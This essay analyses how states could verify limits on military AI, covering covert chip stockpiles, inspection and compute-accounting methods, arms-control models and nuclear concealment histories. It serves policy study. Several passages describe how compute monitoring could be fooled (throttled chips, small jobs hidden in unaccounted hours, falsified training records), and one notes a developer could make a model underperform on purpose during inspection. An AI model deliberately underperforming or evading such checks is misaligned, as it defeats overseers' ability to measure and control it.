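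Scher, a colleague of Barnett's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks a cluster of eight H100s is too small to detect. Chinese universities already buy chips in roughly these quantities. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips cost $1.7 million and were part of much larger contracts. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. If all 56 were H100s, they would be enough for seven projects of eight chips each.

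Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and most of the later tests that showed an idea still worked in a large model. The amount of hardware used for a typical innovation has also roughly doubled each year, and on that trend would reach about 1,000 H100s by 2028. But researchers who were short of chips could probably have managed with fewer, and even 1,000 chips would be only 0.2% of a hidden stock of 500,000.

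Using an idea can take far more compute than finding it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct how much more efficient training had become by 2023. They attributed 88 per cent of the gains, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes: the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and a better way of dividing compute between a model's size and its training data. Both help large models more than small ones. In their experiments, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, but 29 times as much to reach a higher one. The 88 per cent figure is uncertain because they trained only very small models and extrapolated to the compute levels of 2023.

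This fits Barnett's finding. A few people with one machine invented the transformer, but companies with thousands of chips got most of the benefit. A hidden team could probably make its own discoveries and read other people's, but still be unable to turn them into a frontier model. Scher expects such a team to be tempted to do its largest training runs in declared data centres, where reviewers could look for unfamiliar methods.

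Scale also gives less protection over time. Barnett cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a project with a four-hundredth of the world's compute could, after about five and a half years, train a model that would have needed all of it at the start. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest, however, that progress is much slower for small projects, and Plan A would slow research for everyone. The estimate of more than a decade probably depends heavily on that slowdown. Astral Codex Ten accepts that no agreement of this kind will work once a university-sized computer can train a dangerous AI.

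### Military systems that need few chips

The main objection to the argument is that many military systems don't need frontier AI. A drone that recognises tanks must do so on the chip it carries. The PLA researchers who built ChatBIT adapted a model that runs on a single server. If the crop-survey company fine-tuned its targeting aid on eight chips for two days, it would use 384 chip-hours. No limit that allowed hospitals and search companies to carry on as normal could prevent a run that small.

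A slightly larger hidden site could do much more. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours to train DeepSeek-V3, about a tenth of what Meta used for a model that performed no better. At that rate, a site with 2,000 similar chips could train such a model in about two months. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, which also leave out earlier experiments. The model dates from 2024 and is now far behind the best, but it would still be a much stronger starting point than the one ChatBIT's developers had.

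Defenders of compute limits can reply that small military models often depend on large civilian ones. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of PLA procurement documents from three years. It reports that the PLA buys advanced American chips, as well as models trained on American compute or distilled from American models. Distilling a model means training another, usually smaller, model on its answers. If an agreement slowed the development of large models, armies would have less to distil. But they would keep the models they had already downloaded, which may be good enough for many weapons.

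Plan A's supporters could also reply that they aren't trying to stop every military use of AI. A better drone might win a battle, but it would not let one country dominate all the others, and rivals could copy it. An agreement against AI that could give a country such dominance could survive some cheating over drones. This is a fair defence of Plan A, but most of the objection still holds for agreements on autonomous weapons or targeting.

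### Looking for people instead of chips

If a project is too small to find by its chips, other states can look for the people who work on it. Scher lists 28 ways to check that states are keeping to limits on AI research. Eight are for covert projects, and the rest mostly concern declared organisations and chips. He has in mind an agreement to halt work on superintelligence, but the methods for covert projects would apply to military AI too.

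He puts whistleblowers first. An agreement could set up secure, anonymous channels for them, offer them and their families asylum, and pay them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

Agencies could also use ordinary intelligence methods, such as intercepting the messages of organisations they already suspected, following payments for rented chips and watching whom these organisations hired. Finding projects that nobody suspects is harder. Scher thinks AI research is more difficult to detect than past weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are its only inputs with a noticeable physical presence.

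Inspectors could also interview researchers and officials, or search offices and computers under an international warrant. Researchers tend to write down their ideas and results, so a search might find plenty of evidence. Undercover agents could offer scientists jobs on a fake secret project, or ask chip owners to rent chips to one. Scher also includes lie detectors, though he acknowledges that scientists haven't shown them to be reliable for screening. A leader's public order to report violations might make staff more willing to speak, though it would not verify anything itself.

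Several of these methods work best when few people have the necessary skills. Few people can do frontier research, but many more can fine-tune a model. Scher's estimate rises from thousands of people to tens of millions if it includes all software engineers. Many ordinary engineers could adapt a vision model to recognise launchers, too many for an intelligence agency to watch.

AI may also take over much of the work. If AI systems replaced forty of the fifty people who knew the crop-survey company's secret, the yearly risk of a leak would fall from about 5 per cent to about 1 per cent. Scher expects that once AI can do most research, a covert project will need only compute, and he calls secret data centres the hardest problem.

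Some strategists would rather deter covert projects than rely on an agreement to prevent them. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states should expect rivals to sabotage any project that might give one country control over the rest, by cyberattack or, if necessary, by bombing its data centres. But a government would first have to find the project and know when it had become dangerous. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where radar shows fairly clearly that missiles are on their way. With AI, the warning might come from a divided panel of experts. Civilian cover would make this worse, because a government might have to decide whether to bomb a company whose work could really be civilian, such as mapping crops.

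### Where the two views part

Much of the disagreement is about whether small programmes matter. Other states might tolerate half a million hidden chips for several years if the main danger is an AI that could overpower every rival, but eight chips could be too many if the danger is a tool that helps missile crews find launchers.

Even if a government could hide only 1 per cent of its chips, it could conceal military work on the declared 99 per cent unless inspectors can tell what those chips are doing. Vaynman and Volpe think states would refuse inspections close enough to show this, while Plan A argues that new monitoring technology could make them acceptable.

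Chip counts alone cannot show how long a determined government can keep a programme hidden, or how much it can achieve in that time. The best evidence on both questions comes from past cases in which governments hid nuclear, chemical and biological weapons work behind civilian science.

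## Whether inspectors can find military work at declared civilian sites

A government that can't hide many chips might misuse the ones it has reported. Suppose an arms agreement bans AI models for targeting, and the crop-survey company rents time in a declared data centre. Foreign inspectors know where the building is and how many chips it holds, but they don't know whether the company is training its model to recognise wheat or missile launchers.

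Two technical reviews cover most of the proposed ways to find military work at declared civilian sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is a working paper by Mauricio Baker and four colleagues, most of them at the research institute RAND. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is by Scher and Lisa Thiergart. Both concentrate on very large AI models, so their methods suit some limits on military AI much better than others.

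### What an inspector would have to establish

Inspectors would need to learn which models a company trained, what data it used and who wanted the result. A chip count gives only an upper limit on how much computing a site could have done. A power meter shows how hard the chips worked, but training a model on data about launchers could use much the same power as training one on data about wheat.

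Power readings can sometimes separate broad types of work, such as training a model and running a finished one. Scher and Thiergart think a state could easily defeat many such methods if it accepted slower computing. The readings would be more reliable if an inspector recorded a baseline while reading the code and later checked that new readings stayed close to it. However, a program that switched from looking for farmland to looking for launchers might still produce readings close to the baseline.

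Small jobs are also hard to detect at a large site. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 87.6 million chip-hours a year, and the company's two-day run on eight chips takes 384. If inspectors could account for 99 per cent of those hours, the remaining 1 per cent would be enough for more than 2,000 such runs.

Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to work that uses thousands of chips for months. Their methods rely on random samples and approximate measurements, which may not distinguish a small violation from statistical noise. They say states could check compliance with a limit on large models specialised for military purposes, which might involve restricting the use of weapons data in training. But they also say small models may often be enough for narrow military tasks.

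### Re-running declared work

One proposal is to check that declared computations ran as stated. The data centre's operator would report each large computation, including the code, the data and the finished model. Inspectors would re-run random segments of the training on separate computers and check whether the results roughly matched. If the operator had falsified 20 of a run's 1,000 segments, re-running 50 at random would give inspectors nearly a two-in-three chance of finding a false one.

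A match between the re-run and the company's model would show that the company did the work it declared, but that work could still be military. If the company declared farmland images but trained on images of launchers, the re-run should produce a different model. If it declared the real images under a harmless title, the results would match, and the inspectors would find the launchers only by examining the images. A state might also construct a false record that passes the re-run. Baker and colleagues list better tests for such records among the unsolved problems.

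Re-running a computation exposes sensitive information because it requires the code, the training data and the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Scher and Thiergart think a government might one day guard this information as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. The re-run would therefore have to take place in a room that both sides secure. The inspectors would supply the computers and make sure nobody had altered them, while the host would control what left the room, ideally only a "match" or "no match". Neither review treats such a facility as available yet.

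AI chips could instead keep signed records of what they run. This would give the most detailed evidence, and programmers have already built a limited version. But the inspectors would have to trust chips that the other side operates and may have made. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and its competitor AMD's security technologies of this kind. Fixing a hardware flaw can mean replacing the chip, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

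### Testing the finished model

Inspectors could also test the company's model on pictures of launchers and see whether it marks them. Of the technical checks, this comes closest to revealing a military purpose, especially if inspectors can also search the training data for weapons. The result could still be ambiguous, because a model trained on millions of ordinary satellite images might pick out some launchers even if nobody intended it to.

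A useful test has to examine the right model, protect both sides' secrets and measure what the agreement limits. To confirm that the right model is being tested, Scher and Thiergart suggest that a secure part of the chip compute a digital fingerprint of the model during the test, which inspectors could compare with the fingerprint of the model in use. They thought this was one to four years away. At the time, Nvidia's version of the technology worked only on single chips and was not designed to withstand advanced physical attacks. The UK AI Security Institute has used similar technology in a pilot of confidential safety tests with the AI developer Anthropic and OpenMined, which makes privacy software. The pilot shows that the approach can work between willing partners, but making it work with a hostile government would be much harder.

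Measuring what a model can do may take longer than securing the equipment. A developer can make the model perform badly on purpose, and inspectors may not know how to bring out its full abilities. A pass is also weak evidence of what the model will be able to do next month, since the developer could fine-tune it again in two days.

Both reviews consider using an AI system as the inspector. It could read the images and labels, try different tests and report only whether the model complied. Its memory could then be wiped, unlike a human inspector's. This would suit the crop-survey case well, since the labels reveal the purpose. But both governments would have to trust the system, and Scher and Thiergart caution that a system capable enough for some of these tasks may not be trustworthy.

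If the agreement limited how armies use models, inspectors would also have to know about every copy of a model and make sure that the agreed monitoring applied to each one. Scher and Thiergart think the most promising method is to keep the weights inside a few closely watched data centres. That might work for a very large model that people use over a network, but not for a small vision model once someone had copied it to the missile brigade's computers.

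### Accounting for all of a site's time

The company could also declare its crop surveys honestly but leave out the launcher job. To catch this, inspectors would compare the declared work with everything the chips could have done. Baker and colleagues propose sensors that record the chips' power use and other physical signs of activity. If the declared work seemed unnecessarily slow, or the chips used more power than that work needed, some work would be missing from the record.

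The comparison can only be approximate. The energy a chip uses for each operation depends on the type of work, the temperature and the chip's age. When Meta trained Llama 3, the training speed varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day. At the 10,000-chip site, an error of just over 3 per cent in a year's total would be as large as the reported training run for DeepSeek-V3. Precise accounting might require a sensor on every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of sensors.

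An honest operator with badly written software could fail this check because it couldn't explain where all its chips' time went. Inspectors have to assume that the chips run efficiently, because otherwise a cheat could do undeclared work and claim that the time was lost to inefficiency. Baker and colleagues suggest helping honest operators improve their software, and responding to ambiguous findings in steps, from a request for clarification to a temporary shutdown of the chips.

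Scher and Thiergart propose a simpler way to detect large training runs. Inspectors would divide a site's chips into groups of, say, 128 and restrict the flow of data between groups, so that the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. This requires only small changes to existing equipment, plus visits and cameras, and nobody has to read the code. But it limits only the size of the work, so the company could still develop its targeting aid, which needs only a sixteenth of the chips in one group.

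Accounting reveals less than re-running does, especially about the purpose of the work. It shows that a large amount of work is missing, or that none is. Each check's value depends on the others, because a cheat will exploit the weakest one. Suppose inspectors would catch a false record 60 per cent of the time but notice a small missing job only 5 per cent of the time. The company would leave the job out, and its government would face a 5 per cent chance of detection, far below the 30 per cent that would deter it in the payoff model.

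### Asking the staff

Inspectors can't identify the customer from any of these checks. They would also need contracts, payment records and people who know what the work is for. Baker and colleagues suggest that employers regularly send relevant staff to an office that the inspectors guard. All the visits would last equally long, so the employer couldn't tell who had reported something. An employee could also read what the company had declared about their own work. For example, an engineer who had labelled launchers in images would know that the description "crop survey" was false.

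Both reviews rate interviews and whistleblower programmes as the methods closest to being ready, and Scher and Thiergart think states could set them up in less than a year. These methods can also reveal a project's purpose, which inspectors can't tell from the hardware. Like leaks, they are most likely to expose a secret that many people know. OpenAI credited 287 of its people for GPT-4, but five people might be enough for the targeting aid.

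Scher and Thiergart also recommend building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors see fewer unrelated secrets. A state that wanted to hide military work in a civilian data centre would have the opposite incentive, because having lawful military work in the same building would give it a plausible reason to keep inspectors out.

### When inspection endangers the inspected state

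A state may have a genuine reason to limit inspectors' access. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the access one state needs for reassurance can give it a military advantage over the other. They model two states, one of which could arm in secret while the other monitors it.

In each period, the monitoring state either offers a settlement or takes costly action, which could be an attack, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. The other state decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it can then invest in weapons at a cost of k. The investment succeeds with probability λ, in which case the new weapons become known at once. If the investment fails, the monitor detects the attempt with probability τ, which is higher when inspectors are present.

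For a deal to hold, cheating must not pay:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

S is what the two states together save by avoiding arms and conflict, and so the largest reward the monitor could offer for compliance. The left side of the inequality is that reward multiplied by the chance that a cheat loses it. On the right, W is what conflict would be worth to the cheat once it had the new weapons, and V is what it would get if the monitor caught and punished it. δ reduces the value of payoffs that come a period later. The inequality sets a minimum for τ, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. Dual-use technology lowers τ and so makes the requirement harder to meet.

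There is also a maximum level of access, τ, that both states would accept. Inspectors who see more learn more about the host's weak points, so the monitor could gain more by attacking or outbuilding it. The host could respond by expelling the inspectors and then arming. Beyond some level of access, a deal can't leave both states better off than these alternatives. If the minimum for τ were 0.5 and the maximum 0.7, the two states could agree on any level in between. If military secrets in the same building lowered the maximum to 0.4, no level of access would satisfy both.

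In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections revealed only whether the host was complying, some deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. The main obstacle is therefore that inspectors may also learn other secrets. But the basic model has no false alarms, and Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that deals become harder to sustain as false alarms become more common. Civilian cover for military work would probably make them common, so the model may overstate the chances of a deal on AI even where inspections wouldn't expose other secrets.

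| Case | Could states check without inspections? | What inspections threatened to reveal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships between the world wars | Yes, because shipyards took years to build them, mostly in the open | Nothing, as nobody needed them | Naval treaties without inspections |
| Armies and air forces between the world wars | No, because states could convert civilian aircraft factories and call up conscripts | Britain's shortages and American defences in the Philippines | No agreement |
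| Iraq, 1990–2003 | No, because Iraq had hidden earlier programmes well | How to reach Saddam Hussein | No lasting deal, then war |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1980–83 | No, because launchers could move at night | Permitted missiles, stealth technology and radar | No agreement |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1985–87 | No, for the same reason | Much less, after negotiators narrowed the inspections | A treaty with inspections |

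In Iraq, inspectors needed access to Saddam's palaces and to the Special Security Office, which both concealed the weapons programmes and protected Saddam himself. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people planning a coup. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites like these. American leaders took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, but Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

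Baliga and Sjöström cite a different explanation, that Saddam kept up the doubt to discourage his enemies. Coe and Vaynman rely on research by Gregory Koblentz, who found no evidence for that theory and ample evidence against it. They conclude that the two countries would have avoided war if inspections had been safe for the regime. That seems too strong, because Iraq also had reason to doubt that even full compliance would lead Washington to lift sanctions, and that doubt alone could have prevented a deal.

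The British case shows that a state may also fear what its allies would learn from inspections. In 1933 the First Lord of the Admiralty worried that inspectors would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. A government whose data centres were half empty or often broken might similarly worry about its allies finding out.

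The missile talks are more encouraging because the same two governments reached a different result within a few years. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it couldn't accept them either. It later proposed close inspection of a single production plant. A sensor there would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing other missiles' technical details. The Soviet leadership had also concluded that much of its military's resistance came from a wish to hide waste and incompetence. A narrower inspection can therefore succeed where a broad one fails, though AI doesn't yet have a comparable physical signature for a sensor to detect.

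### Three inspections or seven

Governments that accept inspections can still disagree about how many they need. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and Washington asked for seven. Inspections were needed because seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that neither number came from a technical expert and that each was a political judgement about how much doubt a government should accept. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

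Opponents of a full ban on nuclear tests pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion's seismic signal. They were right, but how practical this was depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces a test would leave. Opponents assumed that cheating would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be and what would happen to a country that was caught, and the science did not settle which standard to use.

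Daley expects limits on AI to produce a feedback loop. A state that fears espionage restricts what inspectors can see, leaving doubt about its compliance. Opponents in the other state use the doubt to demand a higher standard of proof, which requires more access and makes the first state more afraid. Better monitoring technology can make this worse. Simple reports of chip use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of breakdowns might show how reliable a state's computing is. The inspected state would also have to consider what future AI systems could learn from stored reports.

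Coe and Vaynman give domestic politics a smaller role. They think hawks are hard to satisfy only because adequate inspections are usually dangerous to the host. The 1963 dispute seems to fit Daley's view better, since four more visits a year would not have greatly increased what the Americans could learn about the Soviet Union. The missile treaty shows that negotiators can break the loop, at least when they find a narrower way to measure compliance.

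### Warning instead of a ban

Daley proposes a more modest agreement, under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set size and allow monitoring while it was under way. Neither would have to limit what it built, but each would be less likely to be surprised by the other.

Civilian cover would be of little use against a rule that required states to declare every large training run, whatever its purpose. But the targeting aid would be far too small to declare, and some models can gain abilities without a new training run, through extra computing when people use them. A government that expected a lasting, decisive lead would also have little reason to warn its rival by declaring a run. Inspectors who discovered a run only after the state had trained and copied the model would be too late to give any warning.

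Even this agreement would need a way to separate evidence of compliance from the secrets around it, which Daley calls "filterability". The inspected state should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on, without having to trust them to ignore everything else. Daley cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but says that doing so for a whole monitoring system, against a hostile state, remains conjecture. No filter could stop an intelligence agency from combining the monitoring results with what it learned elsewhere.

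The technical checks have much the same limitation. According to Baker and colleagues, most of the problems they list had received little or no research by early 2025, and the grants they identified for one promising family of monitoring devices came to only $4.1 million in 2024. Security engineers can usually trust at least one of the chip's designer, its manufacturer, the data centre's operator and the user, but here all four might be working for the government that is cheating.

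Governments could start testing these methods before they agree on any limit. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the verification system for the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley wants much shorter trials for AI, in which agencies, laboratories and chipmakers measure what each method detects, how quickly, and what information it leaks. One trial could mix a few models trained on launchers with many trained on farmland, then record how many of the launcher models the inspectors found and what else they learned about the company.

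## Nuclear weapons programmes hidden behind civilian research

Inspectors have visited civilian nuclear sites since the 1960s, and several governments have hidden work from them. Nobody has yet inspected a site to enforce a limit on military AI, so these nuclear cases are some of the best evidence of how long civilian research can hide a military programme.

### How close civilian work comes to a bomb

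A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. About seven in every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235, the kind that bombs and most reactors depend on. Enrichment raises that share by removing other uranium atoms. Ignoring losses, a plant that starts with 1,000 atoms has to remove about 825 to reach the 4 per cent typical of reactor fuel, another 140 to reach 20 per cent, and only 27 more to reach the 90 per cent that suits a weapon. By this rough measure, a state could do most of the enrichment for a bomb while making reactor fuel.

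Reactors also turn some of their uranium into plutonium. Some countries separate this plutonium from used fuel to make new fuel, and the same chemical process can supply plutonium for bombs.

Nuclear material is usually what reveals hidden weapons work. It is scarce, inspectors can measure it, and making enough for a bomb generally takes a big plant. Satellites can detect the heat from a reactor, and older enrichment methods used as much electricity as a town. Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths to collect specks of uranium too small to see. Laboratory analysis of these specks may show that someone enriched uranium in the room years earlier.

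Designing the bomb itself leaves far less evidence. Engineers can test detonators without uranium and practise shaping the core with other metals.

### Counting the material

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make any and accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that nobody has diverted nuclear material from peaceful use. Each state reports its stocks. Inspectors compare the reports with each plant's records, weigh and sample the material, and install seals and cameras. The opening stock plus whatever arrived, minus whatever left, should equal the closing stock.

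The IAEA judges the seriousness of missing nuclear material against a "significant quantity". The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* gives the official definition as roughly the amount with which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive can't be ruled out, allowing for losses in processing. The IAEA also sets timeliness goals for how soon inspectors should notice that such an amount is missing.

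| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 per cent or more), unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Uranium below 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The IAEA's goals for timely detection are based on breakout time. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that they are set for the worst case, in which the state has already built and tested everything else it needs for a weapon and only has to convert the nuclear material. The agency may accept slower detection where it has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear work.

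Measurement error limits what counting can show. If a plant handled 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements were uncertain by 1 per cent, 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, could be missing without inspectors noticing. More fundamentally, inspectors can only count material they know about. A state may have every gram of its declared uranium in place and still be enriching more somewhere else.

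### India's peaceful explosion

In 1956 Canada agreed to build a research reactor near Bombay as development aid, and the United States supplied the heavy water to run it. India promised both countries that it would use their help only for peaceful purposes. The deal predated the agency's safeguards, so no inspectors checked whether India kept its promise. The reactor, called CIRUS, started up in 1960. A few years later India opened a plant nearby to separate plutonium, which it said it would need for future power stations.

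On 18 May 1974 India set off a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert, using plutonium from CIRUS. The device reportedly contained about 6 kg of plutonium, less than one significant quantity.

India had run the reactor and the plutonium plant openly, so the civilian cover concealed only the plutonium's purpose. In 1971 Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, warned Indira Gandhi that Canada would reconsider its help if India used Canadian-supplied material in an explosion. However, a US intelligence review in July 1974 found that American agencies had failed to warn of India's test, partly because they had given the subject too low a priority. Fewer than a hundred scientists and engineers are thought to have worked on the device.

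India called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The description was more plausible then than it is today, because American and Soviet engineers were studying nuclear explosions for digging canals and freeing natural gas. India had not joined the NPT, and it argued that it had kept its promise to its suppliers. Canada disagreed, suspended nuclear cooperation within days and ended it in 1976. The two countries did not sign a new nuclear agreement until 2010. In 1997 Raja Ramanna, one of the project's leading scientists, acknowledged that the device had been a bomb.

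Civilian cover made India's bomb programme easier to deny and also cheaper, because foreign aid paid for much of the reactor. It probably also reduced the penalty. Exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten their rules, and the restrictions hurt India's power programme for decades. But in 2008 the group exempted India from its main rule, although India had tested more bombs and still had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

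### Iraq's other buildings

Iraq had joined the NPT, and in the 1980s inspectors went about twice a year to Tuwaitha, a research centre outside Baghdad, to count the fuel for its French and Soviet research reactors. They found it all there. In other buildings at the centre, Iraqi scientists were working on undeclared ways to enrich uranium. Routine inspections covered only agreed points in declared buildings, so the inspectors had no right to enter the others.

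Iraq turned to secret uranium enrichment after Israel bombed a reactor at Tuwaitha in 1981. It relied mainly on calutrons, machines with huge electromagnets that the United States had used to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. The Americans had published much of the design long before, and exporters weren't watching for the parts because hardly anyone expected a state to use such a wasteful method again. Iraq called the project Petrochemical Project 3 and built a production plant at Tarmiya without the security fence that satellite analysts associated with nuclear sites.

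Iraq hid its enrichment programme behind civilian research for about nine years. The programme was exposed only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, when the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. Clothing worn by foreign hostages held at Tuwaitha reportedly carried traces of enriched uranium, and a defector described the programme. In June, Iraqi guards fired over inspectors' heads as they photographed lorries driving off with calutron parts. Iraq admitted the enrichment work the following month, and inspectors later oversaw the destruction of the plants.

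Iraq had also planned to use the uranium that inspectors were counting. After it invaded Kuwait in August 1990, it started a crash effort to extract highly enriched uranium from the reactor fuel, relying on the gap between inspections. The war ended that plan. Although all the earlier counts of the fuel had been correct, the agency learned of the plan only in 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

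Civilian cover greatly delayed the detection of Iraq's programme, but the programme was still expensive. Thousands of people worked on it, and by 1991 the calutrons had produced only about a kilogram of low-enriched uranium. Secrecy was probably part of the reason, since it led Iraq to choose equipment it could build itself or buy without raising questions. The calutrons were also hard to run.

### The Additional Protocol

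Iraq showed that the agency could count declared material accurately and still miss a weapons programme at the same site. In 1992 the agency's governing board confirmed that inspectors could ask to visit undeclared places, and the agency began to rely more on satellite images, intelligence from governments and wipe samples. In 1997 the board approved a model Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that states can choose to sign.

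A state that adopts the protocol must declare much more, including uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, every building on a nuclear site, and research on enrichment even if it uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they are already at the site. Under the protocol, inspectors at Tuwaitha could have asked to enter the other buildings. The Arms Control Association notes that the protocol also expands the agency's authority to investigate undeclared facilities. A plant like Tarmiya would still have been hard to find, because somebody would first have had to tell the inspectors where to look.

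The protocol also makes denial riskier. Under ordinary safeguards, a laboratory that worked on lasers did not have to tell the agency how they might be used for enrichment. Under the protocol, the government has to describe the research in a signed declaration, so to keep it secret the government must make a false statement that inspectors can check.

### South Korea's laboratory experiments

South Korea signed the protocol in June 1999. Between January and May 2000, before it took effect there, scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) in Daejeon secretly enriched uranium with lasers. The lasers belonged to a civilian project for separating the isotopes of other metals, such as gadolinium. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), about 14 scientists took part, and South Korea said that only the institute's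 president had authorised the work. The scientists produced 200 milligrams of uranium, enriched to about 10 per cent on average and up to 77 per cent. This was less than a millionth of a significant quantity.

The agency asked to visit the laser centre in December 2002 and again in April 2003, and South Korea refused both times. The protocol took effect in February 2004, and inspectors got in the next month, but the government would not let them take samples and still insisted that the laser research used no nuclear material. In August it disclosed the experiments in its first declaration under the protocol. Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures* reports that KAERI had told the science ministry only in late June, and had apparently thought it could conceal such a small amount of material. Having to write a full declaration may therefore have exposed the work to the government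 as well as to the agency.

The agency discovered an older experiment by taking samples. In 1982 scientists at a reactor site in Seoul that was already under safeguards dissolved a small batch of irradiated uranium and separated a little plutonium from it. South Korea later reported the batch as discarded, unirradiated material. In November 1997 the agency detected two particles containing plutonium in samples from the site. The technique was still new, so the agency treated the result with caution. When it raised the matter in 1999, South Korea did not acknowledge any plutonium work. Further samples confirmed the finding in 2003, and South Korea admitted the experiment in March 2004.

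That October it also declared an attempt at chemical enrichment from 1979 to 1981, after the agency asked about information from open sources. Inspectors also uncovered some production of uranium metal that the August declaration had left out.

The South Korean government said the scientists had acted without its knowledge. Diplomats at the agency were sceptical, and several told The Independent that the scientists were government employees at a government-run facility. In November 2004 the agency's board shared its director general's serious concern about the failure to report the experiments (IAEA, 2004), but it did not refer South Korea to the Security Council. The amounts were tiny, and the agency had found no sign that the experiments were continuing.

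The agency's report does not show that South Korea was building a bomb, so the experiments are better evidence about concealment than about weapons programmes. Civilian cover helped in three ways: the civilian project had already paid for the lasers, small experiments were hard to notice, and the government could blame its scientists. South Korea faced little penalty beyond embarrassment.

### Iran's research fronts

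Iran's Physics Research Centre opened in Tehran in 1989. Iran Watch's *Physics Research Center (PHRC)*, a profile by an American monitoring project, gives the centre's address as Sharif University of Technology and its stated purpose as preparing for casualties from nuclear attacks and accidents. Information in the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) indicates that work relevant to a bomb began in the centre's departments. In the early 2000s this work became concentrated in a set of projects called the AMAD Plan, under the scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. Companies with no direct link to the defence ministry or the atomic energy organisation bought equipment, mostly for enrichment and related work, which disguised who would use it. Iran denies that it ever had a coordinated weapons programme.

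Iran offered a harmless explanation for nearly everything the agency asked about. It said it had developed very fast detonators to prevent accidents with explosives, and that its oil industry later wanted them. A foreign expert working in Iran had spent much of his career in another country's nuclear weapons programme, but Iran said he was there to help make tiny diamonds. It also said that published calculations about neutrons came from work for a doctoral thesis.

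Some of these explanations were partly credible. The agency accepted that civilian use of such detonators was growing. However, the five accidents that Iran first listed to justify the detonators did not match the dates of the work and were unrelated to it.

The most suspicious site was at Parchin, a military complex where satellite images from 2000 appeared to show a large cylinder suitable for testing explosives. The agency asked for access in February 2012. Later images showed Iran covering the building, replacing parts of it, demolishing five structures nearby and scraping the ground. When the agency's director general entered the building in 2015, the cylinder was gone. Iran said the building had always stored chemicals for explosives, but samples contained no trace of those chemicals.

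Iran's cover lasted more than a decade, until an Iranian opposition group revealed an undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002. From that year, the agency grew more concerned about possible military work. According to its information, Iran halted the AMAD Plan in late 2003, then cleaned or disposed of the equipment and workplaces. Much of the agency's evidence came from other governments.

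Establishing what Iran had done took far longer. In 2015 the agency judged that Iran had had an organisation suitable for coordinating weapons work until the end of 2003, and that any nuclear material available to the programme would have been too little to show up in the accounts. By May 2025 the agency had concluded that three sites were part of an "undeclared structured nuclear program" until the early 2000s, and that some of the work used undeclared nuclear material (The Jakarta Post, *IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran*, 2025). Iran had then stored material or heavily contaminated equipment from the programme at a fourth site, Turquzabad, from 2009 to 2018. In its reply, Iran blamed the contamination on sabotage or another malicious act.

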